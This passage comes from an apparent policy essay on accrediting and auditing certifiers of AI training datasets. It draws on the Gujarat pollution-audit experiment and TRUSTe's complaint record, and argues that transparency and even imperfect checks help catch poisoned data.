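An accreditation body assesses certifiers' competence and can withdraw its approval. The Certification Working Group describes accreditation as a normal requirement for legitimate certification. It would help developers avoid sham certifiers.

Accreditation alone achieved little in Gujarat. Nearly three in ten readings falsely showed compliance, even though auditors already needed the regulator's approval and had to renew it every two years. Their teams had to include people with suitable degrees, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

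Those rules covered qualifications and workload, but nobody regularly measured whether the auditors' readings were right. An accreditation body for dataset certifiers could require results from rechecks and planted items before renewing a certifier's approval. It would also need to decide which faults a certifier must be able to find. None of the certification schemes described earlier requires a search for poisoned data.

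### Publishing scope and failures

Certifiers should state in every certificate which files they examined, what they looked for and how, and what they couldn't see. They could also publish their detection rates, their refusals and any certificates they have withdrawn. If one certifier refuses a dataset and another approves it a month later, an auditor who can see both decisions will know to ask what changed.

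Suppliers may be less willing to apply if a refusal becomes public, especially when the certifier could be wrong. A supplier could answer a refusal publicly or ask for a second opinion. Attackers could also study a detailed list of what a certifier misses, so the certifier could publish only overall results and give auditors the details in confidence.

Even limited disclosure can expose a weak certifier. Edelman found 3,416 complaints since January 2003 in TRUSTe's own reports, and TRUSTe had not concluded that any of them required a change to a member's practices. He suggests that regulators either require certifiers to publish complaints or collect the complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

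### The case for an imperfect certifier

A certifier can miss many problems and still be useful, because the prospect of a check can lead owners to correct their data. The owner of the newspaper archive, for example, has a reason to separate reader comments from staff articles if it expects someone to ask who wrote 300 randomly chosen articles. TRUSTe's claim that every site had to make changes is consistent with this, although TRUSTe was describing its own work. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence, because pollution fell even though some auditors continued to file false reports.

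Attackers are harder to deter than careless suppliers. The freelancer's hundred articles, for example, would pass a check on authorship.

Certification also leaves records that other people can check and may later use in ways nobody planned, as happened when stored hashes helped LAION clean its index. Even if a certifier misses a poisoned article, it may still have a dated list of hashes, copies of the contracts and a list of the documents it sampled. A later investigator could use these to identify the article's source and find other datasets that contain it.

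These benefits could disappear if developers rely on the certificate and stop checking the data themselves. Suppose a developer's own scan finds 70% of poisoned documents and the certifier's finds 40%. If the two scans miss documents independently, together they find 82%. If the developer sees the certificate and skips its own scan, only 40% are found, which is worse than the 70% it would have found without a certificate.
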